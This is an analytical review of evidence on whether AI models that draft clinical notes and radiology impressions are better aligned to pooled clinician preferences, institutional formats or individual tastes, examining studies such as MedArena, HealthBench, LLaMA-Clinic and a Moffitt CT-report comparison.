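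Agreement in the Chinese study also varied with the AI model that wrote the answers. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, it ranged from 0.84 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.71 for Kimi K2.5. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower values to a larger number of borderline answers. Another possible explanation, which they do not discuss, is that fewer physicians marked those models' answers. More than 20 physicians from the second group marked answers from each of the four models with the highest agreement. No more than 12 marked answers from any other model, and for some models only four or five did. With so few physicians marking, one with unusual habits can lower agreement a lot. The study doesn't report individual physicians' verdicts, so it can't show which explanation is right.

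### Disagreement about the criteria

The people who wrote the criteria had already decided what a good reply should contain, and Hisada and colleagues found signs in HealthBench that these writers disagreed. One set of criteria awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for the same thing, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria without reconciling them. A reply that recommends stopping the drug therefore loses 3 points overall, which neither writer can have intended.

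Zheng and colleagues have more systematic evidence. They asked physicians from leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of the benchmark's questions, and had other physicians mark the answers. Each question has 30 criteria, and the physicians' answers met 10.2 of them on average, or 34%. Eleven AI models met between 40% and 52%, but an automated grader marked their answers. Answers that cover more ground score higher against a list of 30 criteria. The physicians can't all have been incompetent, so most of them evidently don't think an answer needs to cover so much.

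Their answers matched the criteria only slightly better than the three clinicians' replies to patient messages matched each other (34% compared with 25%). Physicians may therefore differ a good deal in what they choose to write, even if they differ little in how strictly they grade. The small physician component in HealthBench is good evidence that personalising a grader would achieve little, but much weaker evidence about personalising a writer, because the physicians grading replies never had to decide what a reply should contain.

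## Pooling clinicians' votes into one ranking

HealthBench's physicians judged replies against written criteria, so their verdicts don't show which of two replies they would prefer. MedArena, a website where clinicians compare AI answers to their own medical questions, collects these preferences. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) pool the votes into a single ranking of language models, which makes the site a good real-world example of a pooled preference target.

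A clinician types a question and sees answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models. They can prefer either answer, call a tie or reject both, and can add a reason. Between March and November 2025, 357 clinicians cast 1,571 votes on 12 models, an average of 4.4 votes per clinician. The pooling method is still current, although the models are now well out of date. About a third of the questions asked for medical facts or evidence, and another third were about treatment. Relatively few asked for a patient message or a document, so the votes are better evidence about answers to questions than about clinical drafts.

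To turn votes into a ranking, Wu and colleagues fit the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of models a and b, fitted to make the actual votes as likely as possible. The predicted vote split depends only on the gap between the two scores, not on who is voting. A gap of zero means an even split.

In the main results table, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking comes first with 1,128 points, GPT-4o second with 1,103 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet second to last with 865. If these points follow the usual convention, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, Gemini would win 54% of decided votes against GPT-4o and 82% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The larger the majority, the less personalisation can add. Giving every clinician their preferred model would match at most another 18% of votes in the comparison with Claude and another 46% in the comparison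 with GPT-4o, though the ranking doesn't show how much of that 46% is achievable.

### Controlling for style

Wu and colleagues also checked whether models were winning votes because of how their answers were presented. They added five features to the formula: length, headers, lists, bold text and citations. Each feature has a weight *w*, which measures how much a difference in that feature shifts the vote. The scores with and without this adjustment had a correlation of 0.96. In the published scores, the correlation is nearly the same without the lowest-ranked model, whose score is very uncertain.

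This is decent evidence for a common ranking, because it means the better-liked models were not winning mainly through formatting. Formatting still affected the votes. Bold text had a weight of 0.63, so an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than an otherwise equal rival would win about 65% of votes. Lists made an answer less likely to win. The adjustment also changed which model came first, but the new leader is Gemini 2.5 Pro in the paper's text and GPT-4o in its appendix.

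The style adjustment can't detect differences in taste between clinicians, because each weight is an average over all of them. The weight for length was 0.12 (interval −0.07 to 0.32), and Wu and colleagues conclude that length contributes little to perceived quality. But suppose half of the clinicians have a weight of +1 for length and half have −1. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would then win 73% of votes from the first half and 27% from the second, or 50% overall. The fitted weight would be zero and the adjustment wouldn't change the ranking, even though length matters a great deal to every clinician.

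Clinicians did give conflicting reasons for their votes. One called an answer "a bit unwieldy" and wanted something brief, while several others praised the more detailed answer. But clinicians gave a reason for only 153 votes, and they were asking about different things. Depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons for questions about documentation, whereas presentation and clarity made up 60% for patient communication. The same clinician could easily want a full template for one task and a short explanation for a patient for another. A shared model can adapt to that, because the task is clear from the request.

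MedArena also can't show how often clinicians disagree about the same text. Each clinician votes on answers to their own question, so two clinicians don't normally judge the same pair.

### Two worlds with identical votes

Suppose a hospital asks its clinicians to choose between a brief and a full version of a visit note, and 55% of the votes go to the brief one. Very different situations could produce this result. For example, 55% of clinicians might always prefer the brief note while the rest always prefer the full one, or every clinician might choose at random, picking the brief note 55% of the time.

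| | Fixed-taste world | Coin-flip world |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled vote for the brief note | 55% | 55% |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry gap | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Clinicians who repeat their choice | 100% | 50.5% |
| Choices satisfied if everyone gets the brief note | 55% | 55% |
| Choices satisfied by personalised notes | 100% | 55% |

The gap is the log of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45). It would be about 35 points on MedArena's scale, more than the gap between the top two models. The 50.5% is the chance of picking the brief note twice or the full note twice (0.55² + 0.45²).

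A developer with only the pooled votes can't tell which world the hospital is in, and a million more votes of the same kind would not help. Asking some of the clinicians again would. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove both points in general and derive a simple formula for the test:

D_different − D_same = τ / 2

D_different is how often two clinicians disagree about a pair of notes, and D_same is how often one clinician disagrees with their own earlier choice. τ measures the *persistent disagreement* between clinicians. In the fixed-taste world, D_different is 49.5% and D_same is zero, so τ is 0.99. In the coin-flip world, both rates are 49.5%, so τ is zero.

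The formula assumes that the only link between a clinician's two answers is their underlying taste. A clinician who remembers the earlier answer and sticks to it will look more consistent than they are. A repeat test should therefore come after a delay, preferably with the order of the two notes swapped. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) took both precautions in a small study where annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses. They gave exactly the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 repeats, and for similarity in meaning in 19 of 24.

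Saravanan and colleagues also consider that clinicians may find both notes equally good and choose one only because they have to. Repeat choices can't distinguish this from a world in which clinicians' choices are coin flips, but a "tie" button can. Saravanan and colleagues propose asking for more information when ties are common, personalising when ties are rare and persistent disagreement is high, and otherwise averaging the votes. They tested this rule only on simulated data. MedArena offers ties but has no repeat choices. Clinicians probably used the tie option fairly often, because the published win rates average well below 50%.

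*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports real repeat choices, although from ordinary chatbot users. Ten participants returned after three days and judged a total of 75 pairs of responses again. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when their original preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. The margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points, even if the 75 repeats are treated as independent.

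If clinicians were that consistent, personalisation could be worth a lot or only a moderate amount. Suppose they split evenly over a pair of notes and repeat their choices 68% of the time. If they are all equally consistent, each picks their own favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so personalised notes would satisfy 80% of choices instead of 50%. But if 36% of them always make the same choice and the rest choose at random, the repeat rate is also 68%, and personalised notes would satisfy 68% of choices. The repeat rate is therefore the minimum share of choices that perfect personalisation would satisfy on that pair.

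As with the HealthBench verdicts, a clinician may make the same choice repeatedly because of something peculiar to one patient. The hospital would therefore also need to show that clinician both brief and full notes about other patients.

### Votes without intensity

Pooled votes have another weakness that repeats alone don't fix. A vote records which note a clinician prefers but not how much it matters. Suppose a visit note can end with a table of drug interactions. The table adds a minute of scrolling for 80% of clinicians and saves ten minutes for the 20% who look after transplant patients. On average it saves 1.2 minutes per note, but it loses the vote 80 to 20.

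*Distributional Preference Learning* gives a similar example, in which a college-admissions chatbot stops mentioning grants for poor students because most of its users are well off. This happens because pooling works like a Borda count, at least with unlimited votes on uniformly random pairs and a reward model that can give any option any score. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent variation to every option's value. The drug table breaks that condition because it divides clinicians far more sharply than most other changes to a note would. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone.

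Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce people's average benefit. Their measure, *distortion*, is the worst-case ratio of the average benefit under the best possible shared policy to the average benefit under the policy that training produces. They assume that each person's benefit from an option lies between 0 and 1, and that each person's votes follow their own Bradley–Terry model. A parameter β sets how reliably people vote for the option that benefits them more. If one option gives a person the full benefit and the other gives none, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% when β is 5.

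If each person votes only once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. For β = 5, the proof uses a population of clinicians choosing between many possible note formats. About 20% of them get the full benefit from one special format and nothing from the others. The remaining 80% get a tenth of the full benefit from any format except the special one. Every pair of formats then splits the vote 50 to 50, because the few clinicians who care a lot balance the many who care slightly. The special format gives about 2.5 times the average benefit of any other, but the developer can't identify it from the votes.

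Standard reward-model training can do worse than this limit. When training includes no penalty for drifting from the original model, Gölz and colleagues bound its distortion by the square of the expression above, which is about 6.4 when β is 5. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially in β. An alternative called Nash learning reaches the limit exactly. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote.

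These are worst cases, and nobody has measured β for clinicians. They also support personalisation less than they may seem to, because distortion compares the trained model with the best *shared* model. A high value means that the votes led to a shared model much worse than the best one possible. A developer could address that by asking clinicians how many minutes a draft saved them, and still give everyone the same model.

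*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that bears more directly on personalisation. In one population, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. In another, users have ten different rankings, but every pair of models gets the same 60–40 split as in the first. Bradley–Terry therefore produces the same leaderboard for both. The top three models include each user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of users like least.

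Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a related result about training. They assume that the population consists of distinct groups, and that each group's reward is a weighted sum of features of the text. A single reward then serves a group less well than its own model could, and the minimum shortfall is larger when the group's preferences are more distinctive and its share of the population is smaller. In a test with two simulated groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% and 42%. But the annotators were simulated by GPT-4, which was instructed to give them different tastes, so the experiment largely assumed that tastes are fixed. It shows the harm pooling does under that assumption, but doesn't test whether the assumption holds for clinicians.

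### Alternatives to a single reward

Developers can replace the single reward in several ways, but each needs information that anonymous votes lack or capture poorly. The last column shows how each method does in the fixed-taste world with a 55–45 split. In the coin-flip world, no method can match more than 55% of choices.

| Target | What the developer needs | Choices satisfied with fixed tastes |
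|---|---|---|
| One reward | Anonymous votes | 55% |
| A distribution of rewards | Anonymous votes | 55% |
| A reward for each known group | The group of every voter and every later user | 55% to 100%, depending on how well groups predict taste |
| A reward for each inferred group | Several votes from each identifiable person | Up to 100% |
| A reward for each clinician | Enough votes from every clinician | Up to 100% |

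*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes predicting a range of rewards for each text instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that something outside the data is affecting the votes. The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version of the method attributed 53% of the variation in reward to the text when trained on both kinds of vote, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The method detected the conflict without data on which instructions each annotator had received.

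For clinical drafts, this would be an easy way to find the texts people disagree about. It would not show why they disagree, because hidden context includes both lasting preferences and momentary inconsistency. The sensible next step would be to collect the repeat ratings on the texts with the widest ranges.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that learns rewards for known groups from only one comparison per person, even when the groups overlap, as specialties and hospitals do. The method requires each person's group memberships in training and in use. If the groups are unrelated to preferences, its worst-case guarantee is no better than a shared model's. A hospital already knows each clinician's role and specialty, so the open question is whether these predict preferences. Physicians and support staff in New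 York had different preferences, which suggests that role sometimes does.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They scored it by dividing the average benefit of the best fixed mix of coffees for each group by the benefit the method delivered. Lower scores are better, and 1 means the method matched that mix. For the worst-served group, the average score was 1.08 with group information and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so most of the improvement came from not giving everyone the popular coffee, and comparatively little from knowing people's groups.

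When the groups are unknown, MaxMin-RLHF infers them from the votes:

1. Start with one reward model for each supposed group.
2. Assign each person to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's votes.
3. Retrain each reward model on its group's votes, and repeat until the assignments settle.

This method sorted all of the simulated users correctly after four rounds, but those users had clear and opposite tastes. Real clinicians with weaker preferences would be harder to sort. Gölz and colleagues point out that nobody can sort unlabelled people who have voted only once, so the method also needs several votes from each person under a consistent identity.

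MaxMin-RLHF learns several rewards but trains only one language model, to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. In one experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the method learned to write reviews that were both. A note cannot be both brief and full, so the fairest compromise under this rule is to write each kind half the time. That satisfies 50% of choices, while always writing the brief note satisfies 55%. Separate models for the two groups would avoid this compromise.

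Haghtalab and colleagues suggest a different compromise, in which the top few places of the ranking include something for every large group of users. Their method needs several comparisons from each user and assumes that users have fixed tastes and never contradict themselves. But offering a choice works without that assumption. If clinicians can click "brief" or "full" before the model writes the note, they all get the version they want, even in the coin-flip world, where a personalised model gains nothing. This adds a click per note and becomes impractical when there are twenty such choices.

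Training a separate reward model for each clinician needs the most data. If a clinician chooses one style over another 80% of the time, the majority of five votes will match that preference 94% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the majority will match 68% of the time. Those five votes cover only one contrast, such as brief versus full text. Hedging, the order of findings and the use of headings would each need more votes, unless preferences about them are correlated.

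MedArena shows clinicians a personal ranking of the models once they have cast 20 votes. With 12 models, each appears just over three times on average, so much of the ranking must be chance. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 users of the public site Chatbot Arena who had each cast at least 25 votes. The users' personal Bradley–Terry rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking fails to capture most people's preferences.

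That conclusion goes too far. With Elo, a scoring method borrowed from chess, the average correlation was 0.43 on the same votes, so the scoring method accounts for much of the apparent divergence. Users also voted on answers to their own questions, so their rankings reflect subject matter as well as taste. Even people with identical tastes would get different personal rankings from so few votes. Gârbacea and colleagues don't estimate how different, but could by simulating 115 users who all share the overall scores and vote as often as the real ones did. Another check, which would also be useful for HealthBench, would be to split each real user's votes in half and compare the rankings from the two halves.

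## Fitting a model to one institution

A developer can learn little about one clinician's taste from a handful of votes, but could learn how a hospital's doctors write from its years of notes and reports. The doctors can agree on a format and have the model trained to follow it, or the developer can train the model on their past writing. An agreed format may differ from how any of them currently writes, while a model trained on past writing learns their current habits, good and bad. LLaMA-Clinic, a note-writing model from 2024, used the first approach, and a 2026 study of CT reports tested a commercial product that uses the second.

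### Agreeing on a format first

In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) set out to train a small open model, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, to write visit notes from conversations between patients and doctors. The team, mostly from the Mayo Clinic Health System and the University of Illinois, started with ACI-BENCH, a public set of 207 such conversations with a reference note for each. Training was erratic, so they examined the reference notes. Some were far too brief, and others had headings that doctors rarely use, such as "medical reasoning". Internal medicine notes also looked quite different from orthopaedic ones.

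The physicians on the team concluded that they had to decide what a good note looks like before a model could learn to write one. They agreed on a simple "best practice" format that gives the patient's main complaint and the history of the present illness, then lists each medical problem separately with its own assessment and plan. The team discarded the original reference notes and had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write new ones from the conversations, following the format and an example. These new notes served as the preference target. The team considered having physicians edit them, but decided that this would take too long and that the notes were good enough.

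There is a good case for standardising the format first. Format is partly a coordination problem, because colleagues need to know where to find the plan, and that matters more than whether it comes under each problem or at the end of the note. A hospital has to settle on a format only once, and the standard can also improve on current practice. Wang and colleagues point out that physicians write poor notes too, so a new format may differ from existing notes for good reasons.

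Wang and colleagues also argue that varied notes can compromise training, but their log gives little support for this. Training remained unstable after they replaced the reference notes, and one model's ROUGE-1 score (a measure of shared words) on the first part of the note fell from 0.51 to 0.33 between two rounds. They finally stabilised training by lowering the learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the model smaller.

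Scores were generally higher with the new reference notes, including for a model that had received none of this training. The standard chat version of LLaMA-2 went from 0.31 to 0.36 on the first part of the note and from 0.37 to 0.45 on the second. The model was the same both times, but the references had changed, and perhaps the prompt had too. Language models presumably find it easier to match another language model's notes than a doctor's.

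### Training and testing LLaMA-Clinic

The training had four steps:

1. Continue the model's general training on hospital discharge summaries, so that it picks up clinical language.
2. Fine-tune it on conversations paired with Gemini's reference notes.
3. Have the model write its own note for each conversation, and train it to favour Gemini's version over its own. Do this three times.
4. Ask three physicians to pick the best and worst of three notes by the model and to correct small errors in the best one. Train on their choices, then repeat once.

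The second and third steps used 1,358 conversations, 95% of which Gemini generated from sample notes. The first step seems to have achieved little, because models trained without it scored about as well after the third step. In the fourth step, physicians were instructed to judge notes partly by whether they followed the agreed format, so a physician who disliked the format could not express that preference in their choices.

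In the final test, three other physicians rated notes on 40 conversations written by LLaMA-Clinic, Gemini and the physicians who had done the fourth step. Without knowing who or what wrote each note, they scored it from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and readiness for real use. LLaMA-Clinic's notes were at least "acceptable" on all three criteria in 90.4% of individual evaluations. On the harder assessment-and-plan part, its notes scored slightly higher for readiness than the physicians' notes (4.2 against 4.1 in the abstract, 4.1 against 4.0 in the main text).

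Gemini scored highest on all three criteria, although the team hadn't trained it. To produce the reference notes, they had only put the format and one example in its prompt. This suggests that a hospital may not need to train a model to get its own format. Training a small model still makes sense for reasons unrelated to doctors' preferences. A hospital can run it on its own computers, which helps protect privacy, and it costs less (an estimated $800 per million notes instead of $3,000, at 2024 prices).

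Wang and colleagues report agreement between the reviewers of 0.80 to 0.83 and call it high. The coefficient is Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit when scores are close. With the weights they used, a 4 and a 5 count as 94% agreement. If each reviewer scored at random, giving 30% fives, 50% fours, 15% threes and 5% twos, their AC2 would still be about 0.80. Reviewers who mostly give high scores can therefore be expected to reach a value in this range whether or not they agree about particular notes.

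The figure also isn't evidence that physicians like the format, because the reviewers never saw another one. The physicians who wrote notes for the comparison had to follow it too, and the team standardised spacing and capitalisation before the reviewers rated the notes. The lengths were similar, with medians of 118 words for the physicians and 128 for each model. This was a good way to compare content, but it removed most of the stylistic differences that might have divided the reviewers. A test of the format itself would show the same physicians the same content twice, once in the agreed format and once in the one they normally use.

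Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the format reflects a consensus among internal medicine physicians at one organisation, and that it may not suit other organisations or specialties such as orthopaedic surgery. All the reviewers were general internists or family doctors, so the study has no evidence on whether the format suits other specialties. If each specialty needs its own format, a hospital might have to agree on a few dozen, which is still far fewer than one per physician.

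### Learning from past reports

Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, tested a model that had learned from an archive. They took 200 CT reports on cancer patients at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, 50 from each of four radiologists, and compared three impressions for each:

- the original, by the radiologist who read the scan;
- one from a custom model by the company Rad AI, fine-tuned on two to five years of reports by the participating radiologists;
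- one from a general model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which received a detailed prompt but no example reports.

Both models worked from the same findings, the reason for the scan and details of how it was done.

Ten clinicians judged the impressions without knowing their source. The four original radiologists judged their own 50 cases, at least six months after the last scan. Three independent radiologists and three oncologists judged 80 cases each, with some overlap so the researchers could measure agreement. The clinicians rated several qualities on a three-point scale and picked a favourite. The table gives the share of first choices, calculated from the differences between shares that Phadke and colleagues report.

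| First choice | Original | Custom model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists (200 votes) | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Independent radiologists (240 votes) | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists (240 votes) | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |
| *Average length* | *41 words* | *34 words* | *75 words* |

Both groups of radiologists clearly disliked the general model's text. They considered it about as correct as the other two and slightly more complete, but gave it 1.3 to 1.4 out of 3 for conciseness, compared with 2.7 to 2.8 for the others. It typically listed six points where the others listed three.

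The custom model did remarkably well. Independent radiologists chose it as often as the human originals. The original radiologists leaned towards their own text, but not by much. Of the 192 votes that went to one or the other, 105 were for the original, and a coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. (Phadke and colleagues give a p-value of 0.07, but their test treats the two shares as if they came from separate sets of votes.)

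The oncologists split their votes almost evenly. They rated the general model's impressions a little clearer (2.92) than the originals (2.79) and the custom model's (2.76), but no more or less useful.

### Writers and readers

The oncologists may have split evenly because they wanted different things for different patients, such as a full list for a complicated case and two lines for a stable one, rather than because they were indifferent. When two of them judged the same report, their agreement on the best impression had an alpha of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for the independent radiologists. These values imply that two oncologists made the same choice on about 53% of shared reports, and two radiologists on about 41%. If one oncologist had always chosen the long version and another always a short one, they would never have agreed, and alpha would have tended to fall below zero.

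With only 40 shared reports per group, the intervals around the two alphas overlap (0.05 to 0.50 for the oncologists and −0.17 to 0.23 for the radiologists), so this is only a hint. If it is confirmed, the remedy is a shared model that adjusts length to the case, rather than a separate model for each oncologist.

The study can't exclude a mild overall preference among oncologists either. The general model led the originals by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points even if every vote is treated as independent. This shows that these three oncologists didn't share the radiologists' strong dislike of the long text, but three people are weak evidence about oncologists in general.

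An earlier study, *Evaluating GPT-4 on Impressions Generation in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Ong and colleagues, 2023), found a similar division. Three radiologists and two referring physicians rated impressions for 50 chest X-rays. The radiologists rated the human impressions as more coherent, more complete, more faithful to the findings and less harmful than GPT-4's. The referring physicians rated GPT-4's as more coherent and less harmful.

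When writers and readers disagree, a developer has to decide whose preference to train on. Radiologists have a strong claim because they sign the reports, are responsible for them, and would have to cut 75-word drafts to 40 words many times a day. They also know better than anyone which findings are trivial.

But an impression is written for the doctor who ordered the scan. Radiologists' dislike of long impressions reflects the work of editing them, and perhaps professional taste. This isn't evidence that long impressions serve patients badly. If oncologists made better decisions with the longer text, a hospital would have good reason to ask its radiologists to accept it.

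The conflict is fairly mild in this case because the oncologists rated all three versions about equally useful. Giving radiologists the short text they prefer therefore seems to disadvantage the oncologists little. However, the oncologists rated the extent of possible harm slightly lower for the general model (1.05 on a scale from 1 to 3) than for the other two versions (1.17 and 1.18). Phadke and colleagues consider the difference too small to matter clinically. They may well be right, although a rare serious omission would hardly change an average.

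Asking oncologists which text they prefer only indirectly shows which text helps them. A more direct test would give each oncologist one version and record whether they choose the right next step and how long it takes. The oncologists in this study were reading outside the clinic, where an extra 34 words were almost no burden. The study did not ask patients which text they preferred, although they can often read their own reports.

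Training on an archive favours the writers' preferences without anyone having to discuss the choice. The custom model learned from text that radiologists wrote, so oncologists' preferences could affect it only as far as the radiologists had already taken them into account. A committee that agrees on a format can include oncologists. Wang and colleagues' panel consisted of physicians who write such notes, but the method does not require this.

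### Explaining the custom model's success

Phadke and colleagues conclude that developers should stop aiming for a single ideal output and give more weight to users' own preferences. Their study supports a weaker claim, that radiologists prefer a model tuned on local reports over GPT-4.1 used in one particular way.

Rad AI, which sells the custom model, paid for the study. Phadke and colleagues declare that five authors are or were employees who may hold shares in the company, and that two more have contracts with it. They also declare that the funder had no role in interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript, but the lead author, who drafted it, is a current or former employee. These ties could not easily bias a blinded vote, but they are more of a concern for the choice of comparison model, because people with a stake in the custom model helped design the comparison.

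That opponent was GPT-4.1 with a prompt that listed more than a dozen recommended practices for writing impressions but included no examples of Moffitt's reports. Its impressions were nearly twice as long as the originals. Because they were nearly always the longer ones, we can't tell from the votes whether the voters disliked their length or something else about them. An instruction to stay under 40 words might have closed much of the gap at no extra cost. GPT-4.1 is also well out of date now.

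Sun and colleagues' results suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. They asked GPT-4 for a one-line impression, and radiologists still preferred the human versions. But GPT-4 was an older model, and one line may have been too short, since missing information was among the main complaints.

Even without the problem of length, the custom model differed from the general one in several ways. It learned from its training reports how radiologists write in general, how Moffitt's radiologists write, and how these particular radiologists write. Separating the effects of these would take a series of comparisons.

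| Comparison | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| A general model with and without a word limit | Length |
| A general model with a word limit, and one trained on other hospitals' reports | Training in radiology |
| A model trained on other hospitals' reports, and one trained on reports by the radiologist's colleagues | The hospital's conventions |
| A model trained on colleagues' reports, and one trained on the radiologist's own | The individual's habits |

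The existing votes give some evidence about the last row. The custom model had presumably not trained on the independent radiologists' reports, yet they chose its text as often as the original radiologists did. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the original radiologists could also choose their own text, which fits their habits. Without the votes for the original text, the custom model beat the general one by 87 to 8 among the original radiologists (92%) and by 105 to 33 among the independent ones (76%). Most of its advantage therefore also appeared among radiologists whose reports it had presumably not trained on. The remaining gap may exist because the custom model fits the four original radiologists' habits, or because they were less patient with long text.

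It is harder to say whether the hospital's conventions mattered. The independent radiologists all specialized in abdominal imaging, and they may or may not have been used to Moffitt's way of writing. *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* provides some indirect evidence. It describes a model from the University of California, San Francisco. At the university's medical center, the model's CT impressions had a ROUGE-L score of 46.5 against the originals, compared with 40.7 at a public hospital under the same institution. For MRI, the score fell from 51.0 to 24.6.

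Differences in reporting conventions, patients or kinds of scan would each produce such a drop. The comparison also suggests that the institution may be the wrong unit to fit a model to. If two hospitals in one institution do write reports this differently, a model fitted to the whole institution would not suit either especially well.

### What the low agreement means

Phadke and colleagues also found that clinicians in the same group often disagreed. They think this more likely reflects legitimate differences in judgement and communication than measurement error, and they treat it as a reason to question any single standard. But no clinician rated the same impression twice, so the study can't determine which explanation is right.

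The alphas themselves are easy to misread.

| Rating | Group | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Independent radiologists | 0.67 |
| Completeness | Independent radiologists | 0.30 |
| Correctness | Independent radiologists | 0.03 |
| Clinical utility | Oncologists | −0.09 |

The alpha of 0.67 for conciseness is weak evidence that radiologists share an idea of what is concise, because each alpha appears to cover all three kinds of impression together. Based on the published averages and spreads, two radiologists who agreed only that the general model's text was less concise would get an alpha of about 0.65. That leaves almost no evidence that they agreed about which of the shorter impressions were concise. By the same calculation, the difference between sources accounts for only about 0.06 of the 0.30 alpha for completeness, so the radiologists did agree to some extent about which individual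 impressions left something out.

The value of 0.03 for correctness, by contrast, understates agreement. Average scores were between 2.80 and 2.88 out of 3, so most ratings were the highest possible. As with rarely flagged notes, a chance-corrected coefficient can then be close to zero even though most ratings match. The low value therefore doesn't show that radiologists can't agree on whether an impression is correct.

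Clinical utility is a better candidate for real disagreement. The oncologists' averages were about 2.68, so between a sixth and a third of their ratings must have been below the maximum. That left more room to detect agreement, but none was found. Yet the same oncologists agreed moderately well on which of the three versions was best. Choosing a favourite may be easier than scoring how useful a text is. Phadke and colleagues deliberately didn't train the raters to use the scales, because they wanted unprompted opinions, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from raters interpreting the scores differently.

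### Written guidelines and local examples

Training a model on an archive is expensive, and the model tends to copy everything in the archive. A hospital could instead describe its conventions in the prompt or include a few local reports as examples. *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025) tested this with Chinese liver MRI reports. About 10 to 15 example reports worked best, and using more than 20 brought no further gain or made the results slightly worse. At another hospital, replacing the original hospital's examples with local ones improved the results further. Examples mainly made the text more fluent, while written instructions did more to improve diagnostic correctness and put the important findings first.

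Koraş, Bahnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conditioning Clinical Text Generation for User Control*, developed a way to control style and content separately. They worked with the account of the patient's stay and the instructions for going home, two sections in hospital discharge summaries. For style, the model receives an authoring guideline that describes the tone, layout, abbreviations and intended reader. For content, it writes one block at a time, starting each with a heading and a question the block will answer. A clinician can change the heading or question before the model writes the block.

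Existing datasets contain no such guidelines, so the researchers had a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write them from each finished text. They then fine-tuned a smaller model to follow them. The score below averages eight automatic comparisons with the original text.

| What the fine-tuned model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The patient's record only | 0.363 |
| A description of the style | 0.399 |
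| A list of topics | 0.403 |
| Full writing instructions | 0.420 |
| Full writing instructions and a list of topics | 0.445 |

Style and content guidance each helped, and the combination helped most.

However, the experiment makes guidelines look better than they would be in a hospital. Koraş and colleagues describe an institution writing guidelines once for each task, but in the test each text had its own guidelines, written by a model that had been given the answer. The guidelines left out patient details, but the full instructions included an outline, which reveals much of what the text covers. Even the style descriptions alone brought a 7% to 8% increase in two scores that are meant to measure facts. Koraş and colleagues suspect that either these metrics are sensitive to style or the descriptions contained unintended hints about content.

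They also had a final-year medical student write 200 guidelines by hand, which took 95 hours, or nearly half an hour each. With these, the model scored 0.403 on a sample of 100 summaries, compared with 0.415 with machine-written instructions and 0.365 with none. The handwritten guidelines therefore worked nearly as well as the machine-written ones, but they too were written for individual texts. Spending half an hour on a guideline makes sense if a whole department will use it for years, but not if it serves a single discharge summary. It would be useful to write one guideline for a department and test it on patients its author has never seen.

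Guidelines helped less when the model had not been fine-tuned. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.175 with a plain prompt and 0.210 with either writing instructions or three worked examples. Its best score with any combination of these was 0.230. A much smaller model trained on nearly 69,000 summaries from the same dataset scored 0.363. This is the best evidence here for training over prompting. But a model can score higher by reproducing patterns in the dataset, whether or not clinicians care about them. When physicians judged the output in the LLaMA-Clinic study, the model without special training came first.

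Developers can also derive the rules automatically. In *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*, a language model compared pairs of radiologists' reports, listed the stylistic features they shared, and merged these into one set of rules. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on 25,245 examples with the rules in its prompt, and its ROUGE-L score rose from 0.171 to 0.484. Much of that gain came from adopting the expected section headings. The researchers did not test the rules separately from the fine-tuning, so the rules may have contributed very little. No radiologist rated the results.

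An automatic summary of shared habits has the same weakness as an archive, because it records what radiologists do rather than what they would choose on reflection. But a person can read a list of rules and remove the bad ones, which is much harder when the habits are stored in a model's parameters.

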